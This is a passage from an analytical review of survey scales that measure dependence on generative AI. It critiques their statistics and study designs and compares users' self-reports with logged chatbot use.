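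The parody most undermines scales that sort people into addicts and non-addicts. The Generative AI Dependency Scale has no established cutoff, and Liu and Liu (2026), in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, say they used it only as a continuous measure and not for diagnosis. The friend questionnaire passed much the same statistical checks as the AI scales, so those checks can't show that a high scorer has a problem. This limitation remains even though people need friends and don't need chatbots, which may make missing a chatbot more worrying than missing a friend.

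Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) applied a similar criticism to AI in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They counted at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that researchers should call a behaviour addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. In their view, the research on chatbots doesn't provide that evidence. They worry that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of useful tools.

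### What defenders of the scales can say

The critics are right about the word "addiction", but a person can need help without being an addict. Jonas has tried to work differently and failed, which matters whether or not he meets a clinical definition of addiction. A questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out about distress, because few other people can observe it. Kong (2026) takes a middle position and treats problematic use as a poor way of coping, where students use AI to avoid effort or bad feelings and this interferes with their daily lives.

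Yankouskaya and colleagues go further and argue that dependence on a language model doesn't necessarily indicate dysfunction. It may be helpful, or become a problem in some circumstances. On this reading, Marta and Jonas should get the same score, and someone has to find out separately which of them has a problem. This defence is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the score identifies a problem. Yankouskaya and colleagues also don't apply this view consistently, since they define Instrumental Dependency as a form of "overreliance", which implies relying on AI too much.

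They offer another argument that dependence on AI differs from older digital addictions. Many items they had to drop resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as losing control of one's time. They take this as a sign that those symptoms don't belong to dependence on AI.

The wording of the items is a simpler explanation. Yankouskaya and colleagues began with 26 items, eight of them worded in reverse, so that agreement meant less dependence. They then checked whether people who scored higher on each item also tended to score higher on the others. Seven items failed, all of them reverse-worded. Some respondents probably agreed with statements in both directions or misread the reversed ones.

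The loss of these items also matters because several of them, judging by their short labels ("same performance without", "same ease" and "equally certain", for example), were about how well people manage without AI. Marta and Jonas would have differed on those questions. None of the 12 remaining items covers failed attempts to cut down or a decline in ability.

### Links with frequency and usefulness

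A dependence score should not simply repeat how often people use AI. Li, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, gave a Chinese version of the Generative AI Dependency Scale to 982 students and also recorded how often they used AI for learning. They don't report the correlation between the two, but their regressions make it possible to work it out. Dependence had a plain correlation of −.065 with how much students felt they had learned, and a coefficient of −.053 after adjustment for frequency. The difference is the correlation between dependence and frequency, *r*, times the coefficient for frequency, which comes to about −.0345:

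$$r \approx \frac{-.065 - (-.053)}{-.0345} \approx .35$$

Frequency and dependence therefore share only about 12% of their variance. The true overlap may be larger, because 66% of the students chose the highest category, "almost every day", which covers both a daily question and eight hours of continuous use. Still, the result supports the developers' claim that they are measuring more than frequency. Yankouskaya and colleagues similarly found that frequency, place of use, device and the choice between text and voice together explained about 16% of the differences in Instrumental Dependency, although they included only people who used AI almost daily or depended on it significantly.

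Dependence is harder to separate from finding AI useful. Liu and Liu surveyed 1,869 students and found a correlation of .31 between dependence and the perceived usefulness of AI for learning. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, belief that AI is effective predicted both the integration and habit factor (coefficient .70) and lost autonomy (.56). Acceptance of AI was the strongest of five predictors of Instrumental Dependency, ahead of trust and internet addiction.

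These links may exist because people become dependent on AI that works, or because satisfied users score high on the items without being dependent. The second explanation fits the larger link with integration and habit somewhat better, since that factor includes describing AI as an indispensable part of one's knowledge, and a satisfied user might well describe it that way.

Zhu and colleagues found that students who believed in AI's effectiveness had higher dependence scores, and that this link was stronger among students who were confident they could do their main AI-assisted tasks alone. The researchers suggest that dependence may partly reflect strategic use by capable people. But high scorers in the study were also more likely to say that their ability to think independently had declined. The sample may include both strategic users and people whose independent thinking has declined, and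 a single score doesn't show which group a person belongs to.

### Links with performance and thinking

The strongest evidence for a dependence scale would be that high scorers do worse on a task without AI than they used to. Goh's thesis links higher scores with lower task performance, weaker critical thinking, procrastination, loneliness and everyday lapses of attention and memory. Its abstract doesn't specify whether people took tests of performance and critical thinking or rated themselves. In the student surveys, students rated themselves on every outcome.

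| Survey | Outcome, all self-rated | Link with dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 982 students | Learning from recent coursework | −.07 |
| Li and colleagues, 982 students | Persistence with difficult or dull work | −.19 |
| Liu and Liu, 1,869 students | Planning and monitoring one's own learning | −.27 |
| Liu and Liu, 1,869 students | Academic procrastination | .34 |
| Jia and colleagues, 418 students | Academic achievement | −.38 |

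Li and colleagues found that the link with perceived learning was tiny and no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for frequency of use. They rightly add that the adjustment changed the estimate too little to show that frequency explains the link. The links with persistence and procrastination are larger, but they may run in either direction. Procrastination could raise a student's dependence score, for example, because a student who leaves an essay until the last night has good reason to feel anxious if the chatbot is down.

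The largest correlation in the table, .78 between year of study and achievement, is the least trustworthy. If Jia and colleagues' figure is right, year of study alone should explain about 61% of the variance in achievement. Yet their regression, which includes year of study and four other predictors, explains only 41%. Adding predictors to an ordinary regression can't reduce the share of variance it explains, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

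Jia and colleagues also found that more dependent students were more confident in their academic abilities (*r* = .22). They interpret this as "false self-efficacy", meaning that AI makes students overestimate themselves. This may be true, but they didn't test the students' abilities, so they can't show it. They have only the students' own ratings, which were high for confidence and low for achievement, and either could be mistaken. Zhu and colleagues' students, by contrast, associated dependence with declining confidence in their own thinking. The two surveys used different questions about confidence, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little support to any simple account of how dependence affects confidence.

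### Students, translations and comparisons between groups

Most of this research is on students. The four surveys by Zhu, Jia, Li, Liu and their colleagues covered 3,845 students in all, and Kazmi, Ahmad and Siddique surveyed another 1,000 for *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale*. The AIDep-22 is for undergraduates. Yankouskaya and colleagues, however, recruited British adults online, and Alkan and colleagues describe their 640 participants as professionals.

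Being unable to work without AI means different things in education and at work. Wu and colleagues define dependence as being unable to complete academic tasks without AI. That is a real failure for a student, who writes an essay mainly to learn how to write and think. A translator's clients, however, want a good translation on time. If she can't deliver 5,000 words a day without AI, she may still be no worse a translator than she was when she delivered 2,000 before she used it.

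Researchers who translate a scale or compare groups need to check for measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in each group. They usually fit a series of increasingly strict models. The first requires the same factors in every group, the second adds equal loadings, and the third adds equal expected answers from people with the same level of the construct. The fourth also requires equal unexplained variance. Goh found support for the third model between men and women and between the United States and Singapore.

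Alkan and colleagues had three people translate the scale into Turkish and three others translate it back. They report invariance at the strictest level across eight comparisons, including age, education, length of AI use and self-rated knowledge. Some groups were small, such as the 39 people with advanced knowledge, so real differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Oddly, in five of the eight comparisons, χ², which measures misfit, fell when the researchers required equal loadings across groups. Under ordinary estimation, adding a constraint can't improve a model's fit. They may have used a corrected χ², which can fall in this way, but that would make the successive models harder to compare.

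Alkan and colleagues found that the items worked in the same way for 592 users and 48 people who said they did not use AI. This statistical invariance doesn't show that both groups were reporting the same experience. Non-users can hardly suffer withdrawal from AI. They may have imagined how they would feel, answered from past use, or disagreed with every item.

For an employer, the most useful comparison would be between people who choose to use AI and people whose jobs require it. If Marta's job makes her agree with withdrawal items more than her dependence alone would, a test of invariance between these groups could detect it. Alkan and colleagues did not make this comparison or check the scores against outside measures, so their suggestion that the scale could help identify workers at risk is premature.

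### Asking about one task

Hou and colleagues, whose reliance scale was discussed earlier, avoided many of these problems by asking students only how they had used generative AI on a problem they had just solved. The answers formed four factors, which the researchers called reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use.

Under this approach, heavy use can be good or bad. If Marta and Jonas answered such questions after a claim, she might report comparing the chatbot's suggestion with the file, and he might report accepting it without much thought, though both had used AI for the whole claim. They would also be describing something they did a few minutes earlier, which is easier than judging their habits over several months. Answers to "How do you feel without AI?" depend on both a person's abilities and the demands of her job, while answers to "Did you check this answer?" depend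 mainly on what she did.

Responses to these questions may be inaccurate, because people may not notice when they accept an AI's answer without thinking, and students who have just finished a class activity may want to seem careful. The responses also don't measure how well someone would manage without AI. Marta might know every rule but accept suggestions without checking them on a busy afternoon, while Jonas might carefully check each one against rules he half remembers.

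## Does experience raise the score, or do experienced users differ in other ways?

Campello de Souza asked the Brazilian workers how many months they had used AI regularly. Average scores on the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale were higher in almost every group with longer use.

| Months of regular use | 0 | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–18 | 19 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | .13 | .35 | .44 | .53 | .51 | .60 | .62 | .63 |

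Length of use was also the strongest predictor in his regression, uniquely explaining 17% of the variance in scores. He concludes that direct experience is the main driver of sophotechnia. The regression gives this some support because it controls for age, IQ, two personality traits and the Hypercultural Index, so differences in those measures don't account for the link. But it doesn't control for how interested people are in AI, whether their jobs require it, or the year they answered.

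Each worker answered once, so the curve compares different people. The study didn't record anyone's score rising from .13 to .63. Campello de Souza lists this as a limitation, yet he also describes the curve as a course of development.

About 60% of the difference in scores between the lowest and highest groups is already present at four to six months, which is early for something that is supposed to need prolonged engagement. A simpler explanation for the early rise is that many of the questions are about use, so people can truthfully give higher answers as soon as they start.

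### The break near one year

Campello de Souza sees a "break" at around 10 to 12 months of experience, followed by a jump. He suggests that people then move from exploring AI to a more internalised way of working with it. The jump, from .51 to .60, is no larger than the rise from .44 to .53 a few months earlier. It stands out only because the average dips slightly before it. If the 10–12 month group had averaged .56, the curve would look smooth. He reports no test of whether a curve with a break fits better than one without.

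Rounding may have contributed to the dip. People who can't remember when they started often say "a year", so the 10–12 group probably includes some whose real length of use was quite different.

The 10–12 month group also answered at different times from the next group. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so few people who answered in 2023 could report more than 12 months of use. The groups up to 12 months therefore combine all three yearly samples, while the later groups come almost entirely from 2024 and 2025, when scores were higher. Suppose that workers with 10 to 15 months of use averaged .45 if they answered in 2023 and .60 if they answered later. If 30% of the 10–12 month group answered in 2023, that group would average .555 and the next one .60. This gap of .045 is half of the observed jump, and it would appear even though nobody's score changed at twelve months.

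### Counts that can only rise

The checklists cover every tool and task a worker has ever tried, so these two answers can go up over time but never down. A worker who tried AI for eight tasks in her first month and now uses it only for emails still gets credit for all eight.

People's actual use of AI tools may narrow over time. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and counted the different purposes and subjects in each part. Both counts fell by roughly 10% to 30% between the first part and the last. A count of all the purposes a person had ever tried would have missed this decline, because such a count can't fall. But in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, less active users tried more kinds of task as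 time went on.

The two checklists can't explain the whole curve. If all 13 questions count equally, the checklists contribute at most 2/13, or .15, to a worker's score. Scores differ by .28 between people with one to three months of use and those with 19 months or more. If both checklist answers went from a quarter to half of the maximum, the score would rise by about .04.

### Who starts early

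People who took up AI early probably differed from others before they used it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. They rated each household's 2021 browsing, before ChatGPT existed, by the extent to which a chatbot could do what people did on those websites. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. Younger and richer households also adopted it faster.

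If Recife's workers are similar, those with 19 months of use include more people who already had plenty of tasks for a chatbot. These people might have scored above average within weeks of starting.

Early adoption may also explain why workers who began using AI after the age of 25 overtook younger starters after about a year of use. Campello de Souza attributes this to their professional experience. But if older people generally adopt AI more slowly, a 50-year-old who has used it for 18 months is more unusual for her age than a 22-year-old who has done the same, so the older long-term users may be keener on AI than the younger ones.

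He also argues that the crossover reflects the structure of sophotechnic development, because it appears in individual questions as well as in the total. However, it appears in only three of the 13 questions: experience of AI forums, use of browser extensions, and following AI news. If one attribute drove all the answers, an advantage in that attribute should be clearest in the questions with the highest loadings, but the questions on forums and browser extensions have the two lowest. Older workers may belong to more professional groups and read more news about their industry, which would raise some of these answers without any deeper change.

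### Who carries on

People who get little out of AI are more likely to stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people start at the same time. Half of them always score .3 and the other half always score .7. In each period, 30% of the low scorers and 5% of the high scorers quit. After *t* periods, the average among those still using AI is

$$M(t) = \frac{.3 \times .70^t + .7 \times .95^t}{.70^t + .95^t}$$

| Periods since starting | Low scorers still using AI | High scorers still using AI | Average score |
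|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | .50 |
| 1 | 350 | 475 | .53 |
| 2 | 245 | 451 | .56 |
| 3 | 172 | 429 | .59 |
| 4 | 120 | 407 | .61 |

The average rises from .50 to .61 although nobody's score changes. Over more periods it levels off towards .70, because fewer low scorers are left to quit. Dropout can therefore produce a rise with diminishing returns, which is the shape of the Brazilian curve.

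The question about months of use covers current, regular use. Someone who used AI for a year and then stopped would probably answer 0, and so would not be counted in the groups with long use.

Anthropic (2026) faced the same difficulty when it compared new and long-standing users of its chatbot, Claude. In a sample of conversations from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude itself. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points after it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

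Easier tasks therefore don't fully explain why long-standing users succeed more often. These users may have learned from experience, or they may have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and notes that it can't observe people who signed up a year earlier but have since left.

### Three dates that cannot be separated

Even with no dropout, researchers would face a problem of arithmetic. A person's length of use (*L*) is the survey date (*P*) minus the date on which she started (*S*). All three could affect her score. Long use may teach her something. A later survey may find better tools and more news about AI. An early start may be a sign of enthusiasm. If each effect is a straight line, the score is

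$$Y = a + bL + cP + dS$$

Because *L* − *P* + *S* is always zero, adding any multiple *k* of it changes nothing:

$$Y = a + (b + k)L + (c - k)P + (d + k)S$$

Suppose scores rise by .01 for each month of use, and neither the start date nor the survey date matters. Setting *k* to −.01 gives the same scores with a different explanation: length of use has no effect, everyone's score rises by .01 per calendar month, and people score .01 lower for each month later that they started. More respondents wouldn't help decide between the two explanations, because both make identical predictions for every person.

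Bends in the curve are easier to interpret than its slope. Campello de Souza could draw separate curves for 2024 and 2025. People with 12 months of use in those two samples started about a year apart, so if both curves bent at 12 months, the start date and the survey date would be unlikely explanations. If neither curve bent, the bend in the combined curve probably came from mixing the yearly samples.

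### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The average score rose from .289 in 2023 to .364 in 2024 and .421 in 2025, a substantial total increase of about .6 of a standard deviation. Different people answered each year and the interviewers chose whom to approach, so changes in who took part may explain some of the increase. But generative AI also spread quickly in those years, so workers probably did become more involved with it.

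A fair comparison between years also requires measurement invariance. Campello de Souza first required the loadings to be equal in all three years, and the CFI fell by only .002. When he also required equal intercepts, or expected answers, it fell by a further .009. Most of the misfit came from three questions: tools used, tasks done, and how often people explore ideas in conversation with AI. A worker in 2025 would answer these questions differently from an equally involved worker in 2023. This is to be expected for the tools question, because there were more tools to try.

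He let the intercepts of these three questions vary and still found higher averages on the factor in 2024 and 2025. This sensible check suggests that longer lists of tools and tasks didn't cause the whole increase. But the yearly averages of .289, .364 and .421 include the three questions, and he doesn't report whether their intercepts rose or fell.

These models also fit worse than they appear to. The first has an RMSEA of .062, but the same one-factor model had values from .099 to .121 when he fitted it to each year separately. He appears to have used the formula for a single group. The usual correction for three groups multiplies the result by √3, which gives .108.

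It isn't clear that workers saw the same questionnaire each year. The published form lists "Google Gemini (formerly Google Bard)", but Google only renamed Bard in February 2024. It also lists DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that few people outside the industry had heard of before 2025. The 1,100 workers who answered in 2023 must have had a different list, which Campello de Souza doesn't describe.

Lengthening the list could have raised or lowered the later scores, depending on how he calculated them. If he added up the ticks, new entries gave people more ways to gain points. If he divided the total by the maximum, each tick counted for less. For example, someone who uses the free versions of three tools would score .10 on the current list of 15 (3 points out of 30), but .19 on a list of eight (3 out of 16).

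### The adoption model

Campello de Souza also argues that the yearly rise comes from two separate processes: more people adopt AI, and those who have adopted it become more sophotechnic. He counts anyone who scores above zero as an adopter, but a worker can score above zero by giving more than the lowest answer to just one of the 13 questions. People with less than a month of regular use averaged .13, so many of his adopters hardly use AI.

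The share of workers who scored zero fell from 10.5% in 2023 to 5.5% in 2024 and 4.8% in 2025. This trend was tested with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and the reported result was near-complete separation. That would mean the year almost perfectly predicts whether a person scored above zero. But every year includes both people who scored zero and people who scored above it, and the large majority scored above zero even in 2023.

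The size of the reported effect doesn't match the published figures either. He gives a χ² of more than 1,000 for the improvement from adding the year to the model, but the percentages and sample sizes imply about 35. That is still strong evidence that the share of zeros fell. Most of the fall came between 2023 and 2024, and the small difference between 2024 and 2025 could easily be chance.

The results for people who scored above zero are impossible as printed. Given the yearly averages and the shares of zeros, their average scores must have been about .32, .39 and .44, so the regression should show a rise of about .06 per year. Campello de Souza reports a rise of 1,130.52 per year on a scale with a maximum of 1. He probably made an error when loading or scaling the data.

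He also compared his two-process model with one in which zeros are very low scores that the scale cannot register. The second model produced no finite result, which he takes as evidence against it. But this might instead be another consequence of the same error, so he would need to run the comparison again.

Less than a fifth of the rise in the yearly average comes from fewer people scoring zero, and the rest comes from higher scores among everyone else. But the respondents were different each year, so the rise could reflect learning, better tools or a change in who took part.

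### Following the same people

A panel study removes one major problem by questioning or observing the same people repeatedly. Each person's later score is compared with their own earlier one, so a rise can't come from keener users replacing less keen ones. Hicke and Tomlinson had this advantage because they could link each Copilot user's conversations over time.

In one study, people who were active on at least 26 days wrote more complex messages, completed more tasks and had more conversations about professional subjects than people active on ten days or fewer. But the frequent users had been different from the beginning, so the gap between the groups doesn't show that practice makes people better at using AI. Over time, the complexity of people's messages rose by only 6% to 10%, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%.

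Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did over the same period, because newcomers behaved differently from people who had joined earlier. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Hicke and Tomlinson also mention research on WildChat in which users settled into a way of wording requests within three to five conversations.

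These results are a reason not to read the Brazilian curve as a record of personal growth. They don't prove that workers' sophotechnia scores would stay flat, because people can become more confident or learn about AI's biases without changing how they write to a chatbot. The measure of completed tasks is also weak. Two human judges agreed on only 62% of a sample of conversations, and Hicke and Tomlinson treat the measure as a sign of how concrete a task was. People could also have changed in opposite directions, which averages wouldn't show. The Copilot figures come from a single chatbot in 2024, when AI systems could do far less than now.

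In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. Their average score on a dependence scale that runs from 5 to 20 rose from 6.01 to 6.33 and then to 6.87. Between the first survey and the last, scores rose for 41% of people and stayed the same or fell for the rest. The average remained close to the scale's minimum.

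Positive and negative attitudes to AI both fell over the 14 months, so a growing habit of giving high answers to every question about AI can't explain the rise in dependence. People's motivation to use AI rose by .23 on a four-point scale during the first five weeks, then fell by .19 over the following year. A study that ended after five weeks would have reported a clear increase without showing that most of it was temporary.

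Many panel studies are that short. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at an American state transport department before and after an eight-week trial of generative AI. The study can't show whether changes in trust or perceived usefulness would persist. Staff also received training during the trial, so the effect of using the tool is hard to isolate. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every condition rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. Ratings can therefore rise with repeated use, but they don't measure users' skill with the chatbot.

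Research on students has the same gaps. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study by Polyportis that followed 222 students in Dutch higher education for eight months, along with studies of one student and of 11 students. It recommends more long-term research that measures actual change, since students may be wrong about how they have developed.

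Dropout can still distort a panel, but researchers can at least compare the people who left with those who stayed. Suh and colleagues followed up a study that 149 people had completed, and 35 of them didn't return. Those 35 were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and were more likely to have reported a mental-health condition (74% compared with 47%). Their earlier dependence scores were similar, which is reassuring. Campello de Souza has no earlier answers from people who gave up AI, so he can't make this comparison.

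A panel doesn't solve the problem of the three dates. Each person's start date is fixed, so her length of use and the survey date advance together, and her score changes by *b* + *c* per month in the equation above. Suh and colleagues therefore say they can't separate changes in people from changes in AI systems. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) lists other practical difficulties, including keeping participants and fixing system faults during the study.

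### Deciding by lot who gets access

An employer with 400 staff and 200 AI licences could assign the licences by lottery. A year later, all 400 would complete the scale on the same date, and researchers would compare the scores of everyone who won a licence with those of everyone who didn't, including anyone who had stopped using AI. Apart from chance differences, people keen on AI would be equally common in both groups.

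Some people without a licence would use free chatbots anyway. Suppose 80% of the winners and 30% of the others become regular users, and the winners score .10 higher on average. The estimated effect of regular use is then

$$\frac{.10}{.80 - .30} = .20$$

for people whose use depended on winning a licence. This calculation assumes that a licence affects the score only by making people use AI. The assumption is false for the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale, because paid versions of tools earn extra points.

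The people in Suh and colleagues' panel had earlier taken part in an experiment in which researchers asked 89 people to use a particular chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, returning participants from the first group averaged 7.06 on the dependence scale and those from the second averaged 6.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 69 and 45 people left, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Both groups were also free to use AI throughout the following year. The result is evidence against a large lasting effect of five weeks' extra use, but it doesn't show what years of use at work would do.

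When researchers can't run an experiment, they sometimes look for a substitute for random assignment. Blank and colleagues used households' browsing in 2021 to predict who would adopt ChatGPT, then estimated the effect of adoption from those predicted differences. They found that adoption increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive online tasks. The method works only if, after adjusting for things like age and income, browsing in 2021 is linked to later changes solely through ChatGPT. That assumption would be hard to defend for sophotechnia, since someone who read programming websites in 2021 would probably follow AI news whether or not she used a chatbot.

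### Introducing AI in stages

Few employers would withhold AI from half their staff for years, but many introduce it gradually. An employer could randomly assign departments to three groups and give the first access in January, the second in May and the third in September. If everyone answered a questionnaire at the end of August, the groups would have had access for eight months, four months and none. Because chance decided who started first, longer access would not be a sign of greater enthusiasm.

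The January group would still have started with an older version of the tool than the May group. A second survey at the end of December would help, because the May group would then have had eight months of access, as the January group had in August. If the two groups scored similarly after eight months, the start date and the survey date would probably matter little, unless their effects cancelled out.

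Departments need to get access in random order, because if those that ask for AI get it first, the keenest people will again have used it longest. Staff may also share tools or advice across departments, which would shrink the differences between groups. Once the third group has access, no group without it remains for comparison.

Even in a perfectly run experiment, giving people access to AI will raise their scores on questions about tools, tasks and frequency of use, almost by definition. Researchers would need to report those questions separately and check whether confidence, knowledge and the felt effect on thinking had also risen.

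## How well do answers match recorded use and tested skill?

Researchers can check people's answers about which AI tools they use, and how often, against records of their activity, and can check people's ratings of their own skill against tests. Few researchers have done so for generative AI, but their results suggest that people report some things about their AI use much more accurately than others.

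Answers can be wrong and still rank people correctly. If everyone reported exactly half of their real use, the average would be half the true figure, but reported and recorded use would correlate at 1. A researcher relating use to job performance could still use those answers, but an employer deciding how many licences to buy would be badly misled. If some people reported double their real use and others reported half, the average might be about right even though the ranking was poor.

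### Reported and recorded use

Research on older technologies gives a baseline. A 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues found a correlation of .38 between reported and logged use of digital media, such as phones and social media. Scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use.

People don't seem to report AI use any better. In a study that used 90 days of web browsing data, reported and recorded AI use correlated at .329, so they shared about 11% of their variance.

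The records are partly to blame. Browser data miss chatbot apps on phones, AI features inside programs such as word processors, and anything people do on a computer that isn't part of the study. A consultant who talks to a phone app all day would look like a non-user. Suppose browser records correlated at .70 with people's total AI use, and errors in the records were unrelated to errors in people's answers. The correlation between reported use and total use would then be

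$$\frac{.329}{.70} = .47$$

That is better, but errors of this size would still weaken any link researchers were looking for. If total use correlated at .40 with how fast people work, reported use would correlate with it at only .47 × .40, or about .19. This assumes the errors are random. If people also rated their own speed, a habit of answering favourably could raise the correlation instead.

### Uses that people overlook

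*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) had more complete records of a much shorter period. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI, and those students had a ChatGPT account open. About a week later, the students reported whether they had used AI in that session and what for.

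| Use of AI during the session | ChatGPT logs | Students' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any use (difference from students who could not use AI) | 66 points | 61 points |
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

The students were good at reporting whether they had used AI at all. But their reports missed about two-fifths of the times they used it for drafting and editing, compared with less than a fifth of the times they used it for explanations. They were allowed to use AI for everything, so they had no rule-breaking to hide. Some may still have preferred to remember using the chatbot as a tutor. Others may not have thought that asking once for an opening paragraph counted as drafting, although the AI model that sorted the logs classified it that way.

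Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories. The surveys gave a workable idea of how much people used ChatGPT, while the logs gave a better picture of how they used it and what for. Surveys easily missed one-line and technical exchanges. Voncken compared groups and did not link each person's answers to that person's history, so the results can't show how accurate any individual's answers were.

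*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) linked survey answers to chat histories. The study recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, and they donated histories totalling 140,834 messages. Beforehand, they said which of eight kinds of use applied to them and ranked these by frequency. In four of the eight, the user wants the AI to supply an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a finished personal message, as in "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" In the other four, the user wants help with working something out, such as a list of options or comments on a draft.

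An AI model then sorted the messages into the same eight kinds. Only 12 of the 52 participants had correctly named their most frequent kind, while random guessing would have been right for six or seven. They were especially likely to overlook requests for judgements and decisions. When one of these was among a person's three most frequent uses, it was missing from or near the bottom of their answer 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses that left the thinking to the person. As a group, participants ranked asking the AI to decide as their third most common use, but it was the most common in their messages.

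Some of the mismatch may come from how the messages were sorted. The AI model agreed with each of two human judges on a little under three-quarters of a sample of messages, and participants may have understood the categories differently. After seeing their results, 92% of participants agreed that the analysis was accurate. This is weak support, because people often accept personalised reports about themselves. Their surprise at the results is informative, though. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

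These results are a problem for scales that ask how far people turn to AI when they have a decision to make, as the LLM-D12 and the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale both do. Cheng and colleagues studied personal matters. People may be more aware of delegating a decision at work, where they often have to justify it to someone else, but this would need to be checked.

People also seem to underestimate how readily they will turn to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with a chatbot available. People used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who were only asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for the easiest tasks, at 38% against 20%. Because the groups contained different people, the experiment can't show that any individual misjudged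 their own use. Seeing a chatbot on the screen may also have made people think they should use it. Still, people who use AI on impulse for small tasks probably won't remember most of those occasions when they fill in a questionnaire months later.

### Forgetting and hiding

People who are surprised by their own records have probably forgotten what they did or never noticed it, which researchers call recall error. Others know what they did but would rather not say. This is a form of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

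Students have a reason to hide AI use. According to the University of Chicago, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked students how often they and their peers used AI. About 60% said they used it, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be similar, since the students and their peers belong to the same population. When the researchers asked undergraduates in a second survey what could explain the gap, most cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

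The gap is good evidence that one of the figures is wrong, but it doesn't show how many students hid their use. If 90% used AI, a third of the users denied it. If the true figure was 75%, a fifth of the users denied it, and the rest of the gap came from students overestimating one another's use. They could easily overestimate it, because they hear about classmates who use AI but rarely about essays written without it. The second survey collected opinions about other people's motives, which may be right but are not observations of people hiding their use.

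People sometimes admit to more than observers can see. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students were not supposed to use AI or other resources during the tests. Access to AI during the learning phase raised rule-breaking on the following test by 5.6 percentage points according to supervisors' counts, and by 9.6 points according to students' later admissions. The supervisors may have missed some cases, and the students had little to lose by admitting it afterwards.

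At work, the pressure can bias answers in either direction. Employees have a reason to deny using chatbots if their employer bans them, and to exaggerate their use if their manager has announced that the company is now "AI-first". An average across both companies could look accurate even if nearly every answer was biased. The Brazilian workers may have felt a similar pressure, since they answered a student interviewer face to face.

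### Evidence from workers

Few researchers have compared what workers say about their AI use with what they do. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of employees who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant, found that many felt they weren't making enough use of it. The researchers suspected that some of these people used it well without realising it and that others overestimated how much they used it. They left the comparison with usage data to future research.

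*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) allows a partial comparison of reported and recorded use. Teachers in Sierra Leone had access to a chatbot that logged each query under a user code, and the researchers linked these logs to surveys of more than 100 teachers. The teachers reported more AI use than the logs showed, the opposite of what the student surveys would suggest. They may have wanted to please the people who had provided the chatbot. But 40% of those who answered the final survey said they had lent their phones to other teachers who wanted to use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report using AI even though her queries were logged under her colleague's code. She might also have used another chatbot, which the logs did not cover.

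The most detailed evidence comes from paid participants in online research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Of the roughly 500 workers asked directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, 11% said yes.

The others took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing it to anyone. Each person saw several statements and reported only how many were true of her. Some lists included the statement about using AI and some didn't, so the share of people for whom it was true can be estimated as

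$$\hat p = \bar n_{\text{with}} - \bar n_{\text{without}}$$

where *n̄* is the average number of true statements on each kind of list. The estimate was 14%, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 19%. This was not reliably higher than the 11% who admitted it openly, so the anonymity gave no clear sign that shame had kept many people quiet.

Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 other workers, all of whom had used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on a study at least once. This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's, partly because only about 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users. If 68% of those weekly users had used ChatGPT on a study, and nobody else had, the true share in the survey would have been .63 × .68, or about 43%. The 408 workers had a lot of experience on the site, which gave them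 more chances to use AI, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference between 43% and 14%.

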